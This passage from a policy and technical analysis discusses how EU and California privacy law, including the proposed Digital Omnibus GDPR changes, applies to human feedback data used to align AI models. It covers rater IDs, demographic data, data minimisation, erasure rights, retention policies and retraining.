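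The wider exception could help a developer who wants to test whether a reward model predicts Muslim raters' choices less accurately than other people's, but it is less clear that such a gap counts as bias under the Act. The original provision covers bias that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Giving Muslim users worse medical advice would qualify more easily than answering in a tone they like less than other users do. The exception also does not cover collecting people's beliefs simply to learn what they want from a model.

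### Consent, contract or legitimate interest

Processing even ordinary personal data requires one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. For feedback, the realistic options are consent, a contract with the person, and the legitimate interests of the developer or a third party. The EDPB stresses that none of these ranks above the others.

Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if someone's pay depends on it. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent advise employers not to rely on it for most processing at work, because employees can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences. Many raters are freelancers, but those who depend on one platform for income may find it just as hard to refuse. If contractors must agree to have their religion recorded or lose the job, their consent is almost certainly invalid. An optional question with no effect on pay is much easier to defend.

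A contract is a better basis for processing some of a paid rater's data. A company cannot pay someone for 67 comparisons without recording that they completed them, and it may need to check the quality of the work. But this basis covers only the data needed to carry out the contract. It would not normally justify a demographic profile, or a study of how workers' political views affect their ratings. Legitimate interest is probably the safest basis for training a model on the workers' choices, since the developer benefits from the training and the worker's contract is finished once the work is done.

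Users can refuse consent more easily than they can object to a developer's legitimate interest, as long as the chatbot works equally well without consent. They can also withdraw consent without giving a reason. If a developer relies on legitimate interest instead, it can use the data of everyone who does not object. Under current law, users who object must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override theirs or needs the data for a legal claim. An engineer whose employer doesn't know about their Parkinson's diagnosis would have good grounds, but someone who just dislikes the developer might not.

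The EDPB divides the legitimate-interest test into three steps, and the developer has to pass all of them.

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. It has to serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way that works as well. If a developer could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary.
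3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. This depends on how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people as a result and what they could reasonably expect.

Suppose a company wants to train its next model on thumbs-down ratings from users. The first step should cause no trouble, but the second is harder because the company has to explain why it needs real conversations when it could pay contractors to rate answers to invented prompts. It might reply that contractors don't ask the same questions as real users, which is a good reason to keep the question and the answer but not the user's email address.

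The third step depends heavily on what users expect. Someone who presses thumbs-down probably expects the company to look at the answer, but may not expect the previous ten messages to shape a model used by millions of other people. The EDPB considers it relevant whether the processing changes the service only for that user or for all customers. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation. The EDPB also cites the Meta case, in which the Court doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' rights, given how much data Meta processed and how little of this processing users could expect. A short notice next to the thumbs-down button would help the company more than a long one on another page.

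Extra safeguards can tip the balance, such as replacing names with invented ones, or waiting between collecting the data and training on it so that people have time to object. Only measures that go beyond the developer's existing legal duties count. The EDPB also mentions preventing anyone from combining records that share an identifier, which would break the link between a rater's choices, but says this may be unsuitable if the developer has shown a reasonable need to gather different data about the same person. A developer who wants to know whether the same raters disagree with the majority each time could use that argument to keep rater IDs.

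The legitimate interest test is easier to meet for paid raters than for users, because paid raters know that their choices will train a model. In either case, a developer that passes all three steps still needs an exception under Article 9 to process sensitive data, such as the Parkinson's conversation.

### Research and California

The GDPR has looser rules for scientific research. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose, and keep it for longer, if they use safeguards such as pseudonymisation. EU or national law can also permit research on special-category data without consent. The regulation's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work, so companies can benefit too. A published study of how people in five countries disagree about good answers has a strong claim to be research, but routine tuning of a commercial chatbot does not, whatever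 the staff's qualifications.

Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to tell people what personal information they collect and why, and to use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Businesses do not need to choose a lawful basis before collecting the information. People can opt out of its sale and, in some cases, limit the use of sensitive information. Since 2023 the Act has fully covered workers and contractors as well as customers, but it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds and generally not to non-profits. Its definition of sensitive information includes religious beliefs and health but does not list political opinions, so a file showing raters' views on abortion or immigration could have less protection in California than in France.

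### Proposed changes to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included the AI Act amendments described above. Another part, which is still only a proposal, would amend the GDPR. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The table compares the points that matter most for feedback data.

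| Subject | Law in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Broad, with identifiability assessed under the Court's rulings | Depends on whether the particular holder could identify the person | Keeps the definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible after a case-by-case test | A new Article 88c expressly allows it unless people's interests override it | A new Article 88bis expressly allows it |
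| Right to object | Requires grounds relating to the person's situation | Unconditional for AI | The existing right |
| Sensitive data in AI development | No special exception in the GDPR | A new exception | An exception with added safeguards |

The Council did not hold this view of legitimate interest at first. In April 2026, its presidency, then held by Cyprus, deleted Article 88c, for reasons given in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Regulators had already confirmed that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest, so the presidency thought the article added no legal certainty. Several governments also objected to a rule for one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies, and thought an unconditional right to object might be hard to implement. Agence Europe's news report *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstated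 the effect of the deletion. Developers could still have used the ordinary test for legitimate interest, and the Council soon changed its position.

By June, the Council's draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI only in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that is not itself binding. Noerr argued that this would leave companies uncertain and discourage investment. In September, a group of mostly business associations, including the Hungarian IT association IVSZ, similarly argued in *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026) that countries might interpret a recital in different ways, and that long and costly legal assessments deter small companies from building AI products in Europe. The group also wanted binding criteria for when pseudonymised data counts as personal, and objected to a definition of scientific research that required autonomy and no longer expressly included commercial aims.

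In October the Council moved legitimate interest back into the binding text. The privacy group noyb, chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems, called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) interprets Article 88bis as automatically assuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, including for chats they typed decades ago. It points out that the article's safeguards, such as the right to object, would apply even without it. The group also expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data.

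White describes the change more mildly in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reporting that the Council clarified the lawful basis and the need for safeguards. If noyb is right, the third step of the EDPB's test would lose most of its force, and companies could train on users' conversations much more easily. If the article only confirms what regulators already accept, it would mainly save developers some legal fees. Either way, it would change less for paid raters, whose choices developers can usually justify using already. Users would also lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered them.

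The new exception for sensitive data might not cover live feedback. In its April draft, the Council of the EU limited it to data that ends up in the processing without the developer intending to use it. According to IVSZ, earlier drafts excluded personal data in prompts, and the version under discussion in September excluded anything that people provide to a model in use. If the final law keeps that exclusion, a developer will still need explicit consent or another existing exception to train on the engineer's message about Parkinson's disease.

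The Commission's proposed changes could also affect raters as workers. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their data to defend their employment rights. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights (reported by Turki, 2026, on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page).

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). In the weeks before the vote, Germany had pushed to exempt certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*), so its vote was not a defence of stricter privacy rules. Spain, by contrast, wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data.

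Negotiations with the Council can begin only after Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree strongly. Stroebele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation. They must also consider more than 1,500 amendments from other members. In noyb's *Ranking* (2026), which grades over 1,000 amendments by their effect on privacy, the social democrats, the Greens and the Left have positive scores, and Salla's group, the largest in Parliament, has the lowest. The grades come from a campaign group, but they suggest that Parliament could either soften Article 88bis or go further than the Council. Until the two institutions agree, developers have to justify their use of feedback under the existing law.

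## How much personal data does learning from feedback need?

An ordinary reward model needs only preference pairs, but feedback records often also contain a rater ID, a timestamp, a demographic profile, the rater's written reasons and the conversation that led to the rated answer. A developer has to show that its purpose requires each of these, so it matters what each contributes to alignment and whether a less detailed version would work as well.

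CNIL's *Taking into account data protection when designing the system* (2024) advises developers to collect an age range instead of a date of birth if the range works as well. CNIL also recommends pilot studies, and accepts a comparison of results with different amounts of data as justification for the amount used. A developer could therefore record ages in a trial with a few hundred raters, and stop collecting them if they made no difference to anything it wanted to know.

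### What a rater ID is for

An ID shows which ratings came from the same person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a chatbot user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others a secular answer. Suppose two raters compare a religious and a secular answer for two such users, one who has lost a parent and one who has lost a friend.

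| Rating | Rater | Loss | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Parent | Religious |
| 2 | 17 | Friend | Religious |
| 3 | 42 | Parent | Secular |
| 4 | 42 | Friend | Secular |

The table's rater column shows that the votes come from two people with steady, opposite views. If the column is removed, each question has one vote for each answer, which two people clicking at random could easily have produced. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the religious and secular answers equally, although both raters are quite predictable.

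Two ratings from each of two people aren't enough to rule out chance. If both people choose at random between two options, they will each be consistent, and disagree with each other, one time in eight. With ten ratings each, this would happen about once in 500,000 tries. Telling stable disagreement from error therefore takes repeated ratings from each person.

IDs also help to catch careless raters. Before the main work on the Community Alignment dataset, every worker completed ten practice tasks, and about 9% of these were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one of the four answers was an essay. The others were unrelated, such as one about a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests, and over the whole project they removed more than 350 people who failed several checks of attention or quality.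 Without IDs, they could have discarded a failed test but not the same person's other ratings. The tests also had an obviously right answer, so nobody failed for holding an unpopular opinion. Removing the raters who disagree most with everyone else, though easier, would also remove people like rater 42 from a mostly religious pool.

A third use is to model people or groups separately. An algorithm can group raters who make similar choices without data on their age, religion or other personal details, but it needs a record of which choices came from the same rater.

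A random code that the developer uses for only one project works as well as a name or a platform account number for all of these purposes. It also makes a rater's choices harder to match with another dataset. If the developer needs the codes only to catch careless raters, it can delete them after the checks, though it may then be unable to find a rater's ratings when that person asks for deletion.

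### Demographic profiles

Developers may want demographic data just to describe their raters. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, reports that 9% of its annotators were bisexual and 5% homosexual, and gives their household incomes in bands. An anonymous survey, like the one Anthropic gave its early workers, can produce such figures without linking anyone's sexuality to their ratings. Developers need a more specific reason to keep that link, such as finding out whether poorer raters get less useful financial advice.

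Checking whether a model serves one group worse requires linking ratings to raters' traits. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, researchers drew samples of raters from the US data, had each sample choose its favourite of 21 models, and calculated how well that choice would suit other people. Samples of 100 white people seemed to choose models that suited the population as a whole better than the choices of representative samples of the same size, but non-white people were worse off. Without data on ethnicity, the researchers would have seen only the better average.

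This check needed only two broad categories, but broad categories can mislead. In PRISM, 47 of the 50 people born in the Middle East come from Israel, so a result for "the Middle East" is mostly a result for Israelis. Grouping people also takes judgement. PRISM's respondents described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different descriptions of ethnicity and 137 of religion. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to sort these, but it made errors, such as classifying "American" as white, so two of the researchers checked the categories by hand. They published the original wording along with the categories so that others can regroup the answers, but an unusual description could help to identify someone.

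### Reasons, times and conversations

A written reason gives information that a choice between two answers doesn't. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do when asked. Some PRISM respondents, for example, wanted a humanlike assistant, and others rejected the idea. Choosing a chatty answer doesn't show whether the rater always wants that style.

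A developer could reduce the risk by sorting reasons into categories and deleting the text. This would lose some information, because people don't always sort text the same way. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the PRISM answers, the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody can correct a bad category once the text is gone. Asking for fewer reasons avoids this problem. In Community Alignment, 44% of comparisons have an explanation, and the researchers also used the explanations to find people who weren't doing the work properly.

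The exact time is much easier to give up. PRISM collected its conversations in late 2023, and people talked about Christmas and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict more than they might have in another month. Two cyberattacks also interrupted some sessions. Researchers can account for both the timely topics and the interruptions with the date alone. A study of whether tired raters choose differently needs the order of their ratings and perhaps the seconds spent on each, but not the time of day. Removing exact dates from a public dataset also makes it harder to match against other records, as the Netflix attack shows.

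The conversation is the hardest part to remove, but a developer can drop earlier messages that the answer doesn't depend on, replace names, or supply the prompts itself. For the Community Alignment dataset, a model instructed to avoid several topics, including health and politics, generated 1,146 English prompts, and professional translators translated them into the dataset's other languages. Supplying the prompts also lets many people judge the same one. For each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, at least ten people rated the answers, which gives a direct measure of disagreement. But the researchers also had workers write prompts, to cover real use better. A developer that relied only on safe, invented questions would learn little about how to help someone with Parkinson's disease.

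### Two datasets that keep the connection

PRISM and Community Alignment both connect each rating to a person and a profile, because their creators wanted to study disagreement.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Born in 75, living in 38 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
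| Feedback | 68,371 answers, each with a score from 1 to 100 | 233,319 comparisons, each with four answers |
| Language | About 99% English | 66% of comparisons not in English |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Personal details | Age group, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, marital status, work, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Age group, gender, education, ethnicity, political orientation, country |

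PRISM's researchers told participants they would publish the data under numeric IDs, and each participant ticked a box to agree. Participants could choose "prefer not to say" for any demographic question and still receive full pay. They had 14 days to withdraw their data. The published terms are more generous, with a promise to remove a person's entries within 30 days of confirming their identity. They also forbid users of the data from trying to identify anyone.

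Before publication, the researchers ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts by participants, which the researchers read and found to contain no personal details. However, the software would not have flagged the message from Cho and Sun's engineer, because it contains neither a phone number nor an email address.

PRISM's wide reach also creates a privacy risk, because twenty-three countries of birth appear only once. Somebody who knows that a friend from Tonga took part could immediately find that friend's record, including their religion and conversations. Grouping countries by region wouldn't prevent this, because the Tongan is also the only person in the "Oceania" group, which excludes Australia and New Zealand.

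Community Alignment uses broader categories. In France, for example, "ethnicity" means only immigrant or non-immigrant, though this is because official statistics there include little data on ethnicity. The researchers asked workers to leave out names, addresses and anything else that could identify them, but also to discuss something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. That is hard to do without revealing personal information. The dataset has more ratings per person than PRISM, so it suits research on whether the same people keep disagreeing, while PRISM suits research on countries that other datasets leave out.

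### Do demographics help to predict what people think?

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three datasets in which several people judged whether a text was offensive. It compared language models that saw only the text with models that also saw the rater's demographic profile. Some of the models given a profile also had to reason about how it might affect the rater's reaction. The table shows average results for models that the researchers trained for the task. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The errors are average squared differences between the predicted and actual share of people who found a text offensive, so lower is better.

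| Information used | Accuracy for individuals | Error for groups | Error for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.3% | 0.198 | 0.120 |
| Text and profile | 58.0% | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Text, profile and reasoning about it | 56.5% | 0.181 | 0.075 |

Profiles did not improve predictions for individuals, but they did for groups and for the population. Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each judgement into three parts:

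judgement = average view of the text + effect of the person's demographics + individual difference

People differ widely in how they judge the same text, and no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Averaging the judgments of 25 people reduces the variance due to individual differences to a twenty-fifth, if the differences are independent, but the small demographic effect remains and becomes easier to see.

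Asking users for their religion therefore does little to help a developer personalise answers. It is more useful for learning how Muslim users in general would react to an answer, which requires only a broad label on each rating. The study is about offensive text, though, and demographics may matter more or less for other preferences.

The profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of what the whole crowd would think, even though these shouldn't depend on who one rater is. Without profiles, the models predicted that 37% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of people. With profiles, that share fell to about 26%, closer to the true figure of 17%. The profiles seem to have made the models less likely to assume that everyone agrees. Invented profiles might do this just as well, without anybody having to disclose their own details.

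### Do more ratings per person help?

Another way to predict people's judgements is to ignore demographics and collect more ratings from each person. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict people's ratings from patterns in earlier ratings, without demographic data. They used 46 English-language datasets, with tasks such as rating hate speech or politeness.

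For each rater, the researchers measured how often other people rated the same texts differently and how few of the dataset's texts the rater had rated. They compared both figures with the algorithms' squared error for that rater, on a scale where the worst possible error is 1. Errors were 0.025 larger for each standard deviation of disagreement. They were only 0.001 larger for each standard deviation fewer ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.003. This second link is not statistically significant, and even the top of its interval is far below the figure for disagreement.

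Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy probably lose little by holding back ratings. That is plausible, but the study compares different people instead of removing ratings from one person and measuring how the predictions change. People who rate a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't. Every rater had at least one rating in the training data, so the result doesn't apply to people who contribute nothing. Better algorithms might also make more use of long histories.

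The result for disagreement is more worrying for alignment, because the algorithms are worst at predicting people with unusual opinions. The researchers needed rater IDs to find this. Collecting more data from these people doesn't seem to be an easy solution, and a long record of unusual choices is also the easiest to recognise.

### More informative choices

A developer can also learn more from each rating by offering answers that differ. Developers usually have one or more models write several answers independently, and these are often similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested 21 models on everyday questions. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model included none that reflected traditional values, or none that reflected "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security. If every answer to the grieving user is secular, the ratings won't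 show that some raters wanted a religious one, however much the developer knows about them.

The researchers told a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. They then tested how well a small Llama model could learn a preference for survival values from different sets of answers to PRISM's prompts. Another model rated the answers, always trying to pick the one closer to those values. After training with DPO on ordinary answers from one model, the Llama model's answers were closer to survival values than the original model's 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. The figure was 62% with PRISM's original answers from 21 models and 81% with the deliberately varied answers from one model.

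*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* suggests that a developer could learn about some preferences from fewer ratings. But the more useful ratings are also more sensitive, because a clear choice between a religious and a secular answer reveals more about a person's beliefs than a choice between two similar answers.

### Replacing ratings with written principles

Some methods need far fewer ratings from people. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two answers against a written principle and picks the one that fits better. Its choices replace workers' choices as training data. People still write the principles, and in the original version they also supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. People also have to check the AI's judgement. The rater model in the Llama experiment agreed with human labels on 86% of test comparisons for one pair of values and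 78% for another. In these tests, it only had to recognise a value that the researchers had named, which is easier than working out what people want.

Principles can also leave people out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the work of AI labs for its principles. Under one principle, the model should choose the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience". This wording treats most of the world as having the same taste.

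Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. This needs much less personal data than collecting millions of ratings, and the final list of principles contains none. The voting software did have to link each person's votes, because it groups people who vote alike. Anthropic favoured statements with broad support across the groups, so a principle that mattered greatly to a few people was unlikely to make the list. The process also excluded people outside the United States. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other attempt to open Constitutional AI to the public.

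More recently, Anthropic has trained models on explanations of how they should behave and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well, reduced misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. These methods don't need ratings from the public. They rely on the judgement of the people who write the constitution and decide what counts as misbehaviour, so they could miss the views of anyone who disagrees. They also seem better suited to teaching a model not to deceive people than to finding out how different people want to be comforted.

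Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use a language model to estimate people's opinions. Their method starts with public statistics on the age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity of a country's population. It multiplies the percentages to estimate the size of each combined group, so if 30% of people are Catholic and 20% have a degree, it assumes that 6% are Catholics with a degree. The language model writes several perspectives for each group and predicts how someone with each perspective would answer a survey question. The method then averages the predictions.

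The method trains on no survey answers. On survey questions from 131 countries, it reduced the distance between estimated and real opinions by 13–25%, depending on the language model, compared with an earlier method that also trained on none. On a separate test, it also beat models trained on real survey answers in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the model trained on real answers was clearly better, with a distance of 0.217 against 0.292.

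This might be enough for a rough picture of national opinion. But Wu and colleagues could measure the errors only because real people had answered the surveys. The multiplication is wrong wherever traits are correlated, as religion and education often are. The perspectives are a model's predictions of what, say, an older Catholic woman thinks, and they are likely to be least reliable for groups that appear rarely in its training data.

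### What a developer can leave out

A developer that trains one model for everyone can remove names, account numbers, exact ages and times of day from its feedback data and lose almost nothing useful. If it only wants to describe its raters, an anonymous survey is enough. It should keep a random code for each rater until it has removed the careless ones. It should keep the codes longer only if it wants to find out whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority, which was a good reason for PRISM and Community Alignment to keep them.

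Testing how well a model serves a particular group justifies asking about the relevant trait, but not collecting a full profile of every rater. It may be enough to ask only a separate test group. On present evidence, personalisation is a weak reason to collect demographics, since a person's own choices show more directly what they want. Sexual orientation and income should stay out of the feedback records unless a study is about them.

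When a developer wants to know why people disagree, it is worth collecting written reasons from a sample of raters. Invented prompts can replace real conversations for many everyday tasks, but a developer may need to see what people actually ask about illness, grief or trouble at work. In that case, it can ask permission to use a small number of these conversations instead of keeping all of them.

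## Can a person's feedback be deleted after a model has been trained on it?

A user who agrees to share a conversation may change their mind a year later. By then their feedback may be in the stored record, in the datasets and reward models made from that record, and in the finished model. Deleting the record is easy if the developer can find it, but deleting the datasets takes more work because people copy them. Regulators disagree about whether the law applies to the finished model, and engineers have no efficient way to remove one person's influence from the model and prove they have done so.

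### What the right to erasure covers

Article 17 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a controller to erase a person's data "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. Four of them matter most for feedback:

- The developer no longer needs the data for its purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the developer has no other lawful basis.
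- The person objects, and the developer has no overriding reason to continue.
- The developer processed the data unlawfully.

Someone who gave consent has a stronger right to deletion than a contractor, because they can simply withdraw that consent, while a contractor has to object and give reasons.

A developer may refuse to delete data that it needs for legal claims or to comply with EU or national law. Researchers may also refuse if deleting the data would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one person from a survey of 1,500 usually would not do so, which means researchers cannot use this exception to refuse every request.

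The right to erasure covers every copy that still relates to an identifiable person. A developer that deletes a thumbs-down from its logs must also delete it from the training files it made from those logs. If the developer has published the data, it must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. That may not achieve much for a dataset as widely used as HH-RLHF.

The reward model and the finished model contain numbers instead of records, so the right to deletion applies to them only if those numbers count as personal data. Withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, but if a model still contains someone's data, the developer needs a lawful basis to keep storing and running that model.

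### What Anthropic and Google keep

When a user of Claude presses thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Before using the feedback, the company unlinks it from the user ID, such as an email address. Anthropic may train models on the feedback but does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

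When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to remove it from storage within 30 days and not to train future models on it. The chat stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way. Anthropic keeps feedback for a separate five-year period, and does not explain there whether deleting the original chat also deletes the copy stored with the rating.

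Anthropic announced the five-year retention period in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which gave users until October 2025 to accept the new terms. Chats are still kept for 30 days if the user refuses to let Anthropic train on them, but the five-year period applies to everyone's feedback. Pressing a feedback button can therefore cause a chat to be kept for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's earlier policy, *How long do you store personal data*, allowed feedback to be kept for ten years.

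Anthropic does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but the business version of its *Is my data used for model training?* allows it to do so after an employee rates an answer. Companies on its Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, users can delete their activity at any time, but this doesn't delete chats that human reviewers have seen. Google keeps those chats for up to three years, along with related data such as the user's language, device type, location information and feedback. Google says this is because the chats are no longer connected to the user's account.

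A user can turn off the setting that saves chats and lets Google train on them. If that user then sends feedback, Google collects it along with up to 24 hours of their chats, including any uploaded files. If Google's staff review the feedback and chats, Google keeps them for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

### Records that nobody can find

Both companies remove the link between feedback and the user's account to protect users, which is in line with the principle of data minimisation. But when someone asks for their feedback to be deleted, the company may no longer know which records came from that person.

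Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that does not need to know who people are does not have to keep or collect identifying information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person, it must tell them so where possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies enough extra information for the controller to find the data. *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise describes telling the person as the first step, after which they may offer more information.

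Cho and Sun's engineer with Parkinson's disease could give a rough date and a sentence from the message, and a text search would probably find the conversation. The details that make the conversation easy to find also make it personal data, even without the user ID. A company could not refuse the engineer's request merely because it had disconnected the chat from the account.

A contractor who made 6,500 comparisons is in a worse position, because nobody remembers that many choices. If the developer has deleted the worker numbers, it can truthfully say that it cannot find the contractor's ratings. Article 11 does not remove the contractor's right to object under Article 21, but the developer can hardly stop using ratings it cannot find.

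A developer can keep deletion possible without holding people's names itself. It could give users a random code when they press thumbs down and store the code with the feedback record but not with the account, so that only the user could connect the two. For paid raters, the labelling company could keep the list of names and pass on deletion requests, while the developer holds only worker numbers. Both arrangements keep a little more data than deleting every identifier would.

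The EDPB suggests that developers relying on legitimate interest could also offer erasure to people who meet none of the grounds in Article 17. This would help contractors who have no special reason to object, but only if the developer can still find their ratings.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

A company may also have to keep records that it can find and wants to delete. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* dates the order to 13 May and notes that it covered even temporary chats. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that the court refused to narrow the order days later.

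OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to keep them affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most developers who used its models through the API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing anything. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system for legal purposes only, so it could not train on chats held under the order.

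For Europeans, the order conflicted with Article 17 of the GDPR. Its exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have been hard to argue that a defence against a newspaper required keeping every deleted chat in Europe.

The two sides negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever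 the users were.

In January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026), and OpenAI says it complied (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*). In March a judge ordered it to produce another 88 million (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). De-identification probably protects most of these users, but not one whose message is as distinctive as the engineer's.

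### Does a finished model contain personal data?

According to the EDPB, the answer depends on the model. Its Opinion 28/2024 treats a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data the developer used: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that the data could come out in response to queries, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain it. The test takes into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

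Regulators should normally expect a thorough assessment before accepting that a model is anonymous. They may ask for less testing of an internal model than of one anybody can download, which helps developers that keep their reward models internal.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, which are not personal data even if the training data was. On this view, people can ask for data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs to be deleted, but they have no right to have the model itself changed. The authority also argued that unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the model.

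The EDPB has the better argument for conversation text, since extraction attacks have recovered near copies of training examples. A diagnosis doesn't seem to stop being personal data just because a model stores it in an unusual format. Hamburg's conclusion is more plausible for a reward model that learned only from contractors' choices between answers to invented prompts. Even then, a series of choices by one person might leave a trace, and training directly on those choices with DPO leaves more of a trace than older RLHF does.

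Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to erase that part of the dataset. If the unlawful part can't be separated, they can order it to erase the whole dataset and even the model. The order must be proportionate, and regulators can consider that retraining might solve the problem. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, but regulators can still penalise the developer for the training.

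CNIL expects developers to consider retraining if a model is not anonymous and they still have the training data. They can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts other measures, such as filters that prevent a chatbot from producing personal data. A filter can keep a diagnosis out of the answers, but it doesn't change the model, so it offers no protection if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

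US regulators have ordered companies to delete entire models without first asking whether the models contained personal data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept users' photos after they closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC required similar deletions from the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, in 2022 and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

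These settlements penalize companies for how they obtained or used data, so they do not give an individual rater the right to have a model deleted. None of them involved a large language model. Still, a chatbot company that trained a model on conversations it had promised not to use might have to delete the model, even if it reveals nothing about anyone.

### Training again without the person

The surest method is to train the model again without the deleted feedback. The developer removes the person's records from the dataset, trains a new reward model, and repeats the alignment of the main model. It does not have to repeat the much longer initial training on ordinary text, because that training didn't use the feedback. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, less than 2% of the 3,640 for GPT-3's initial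 training. Newer models get far more reinforcement learning, so the share is now probably much higher.

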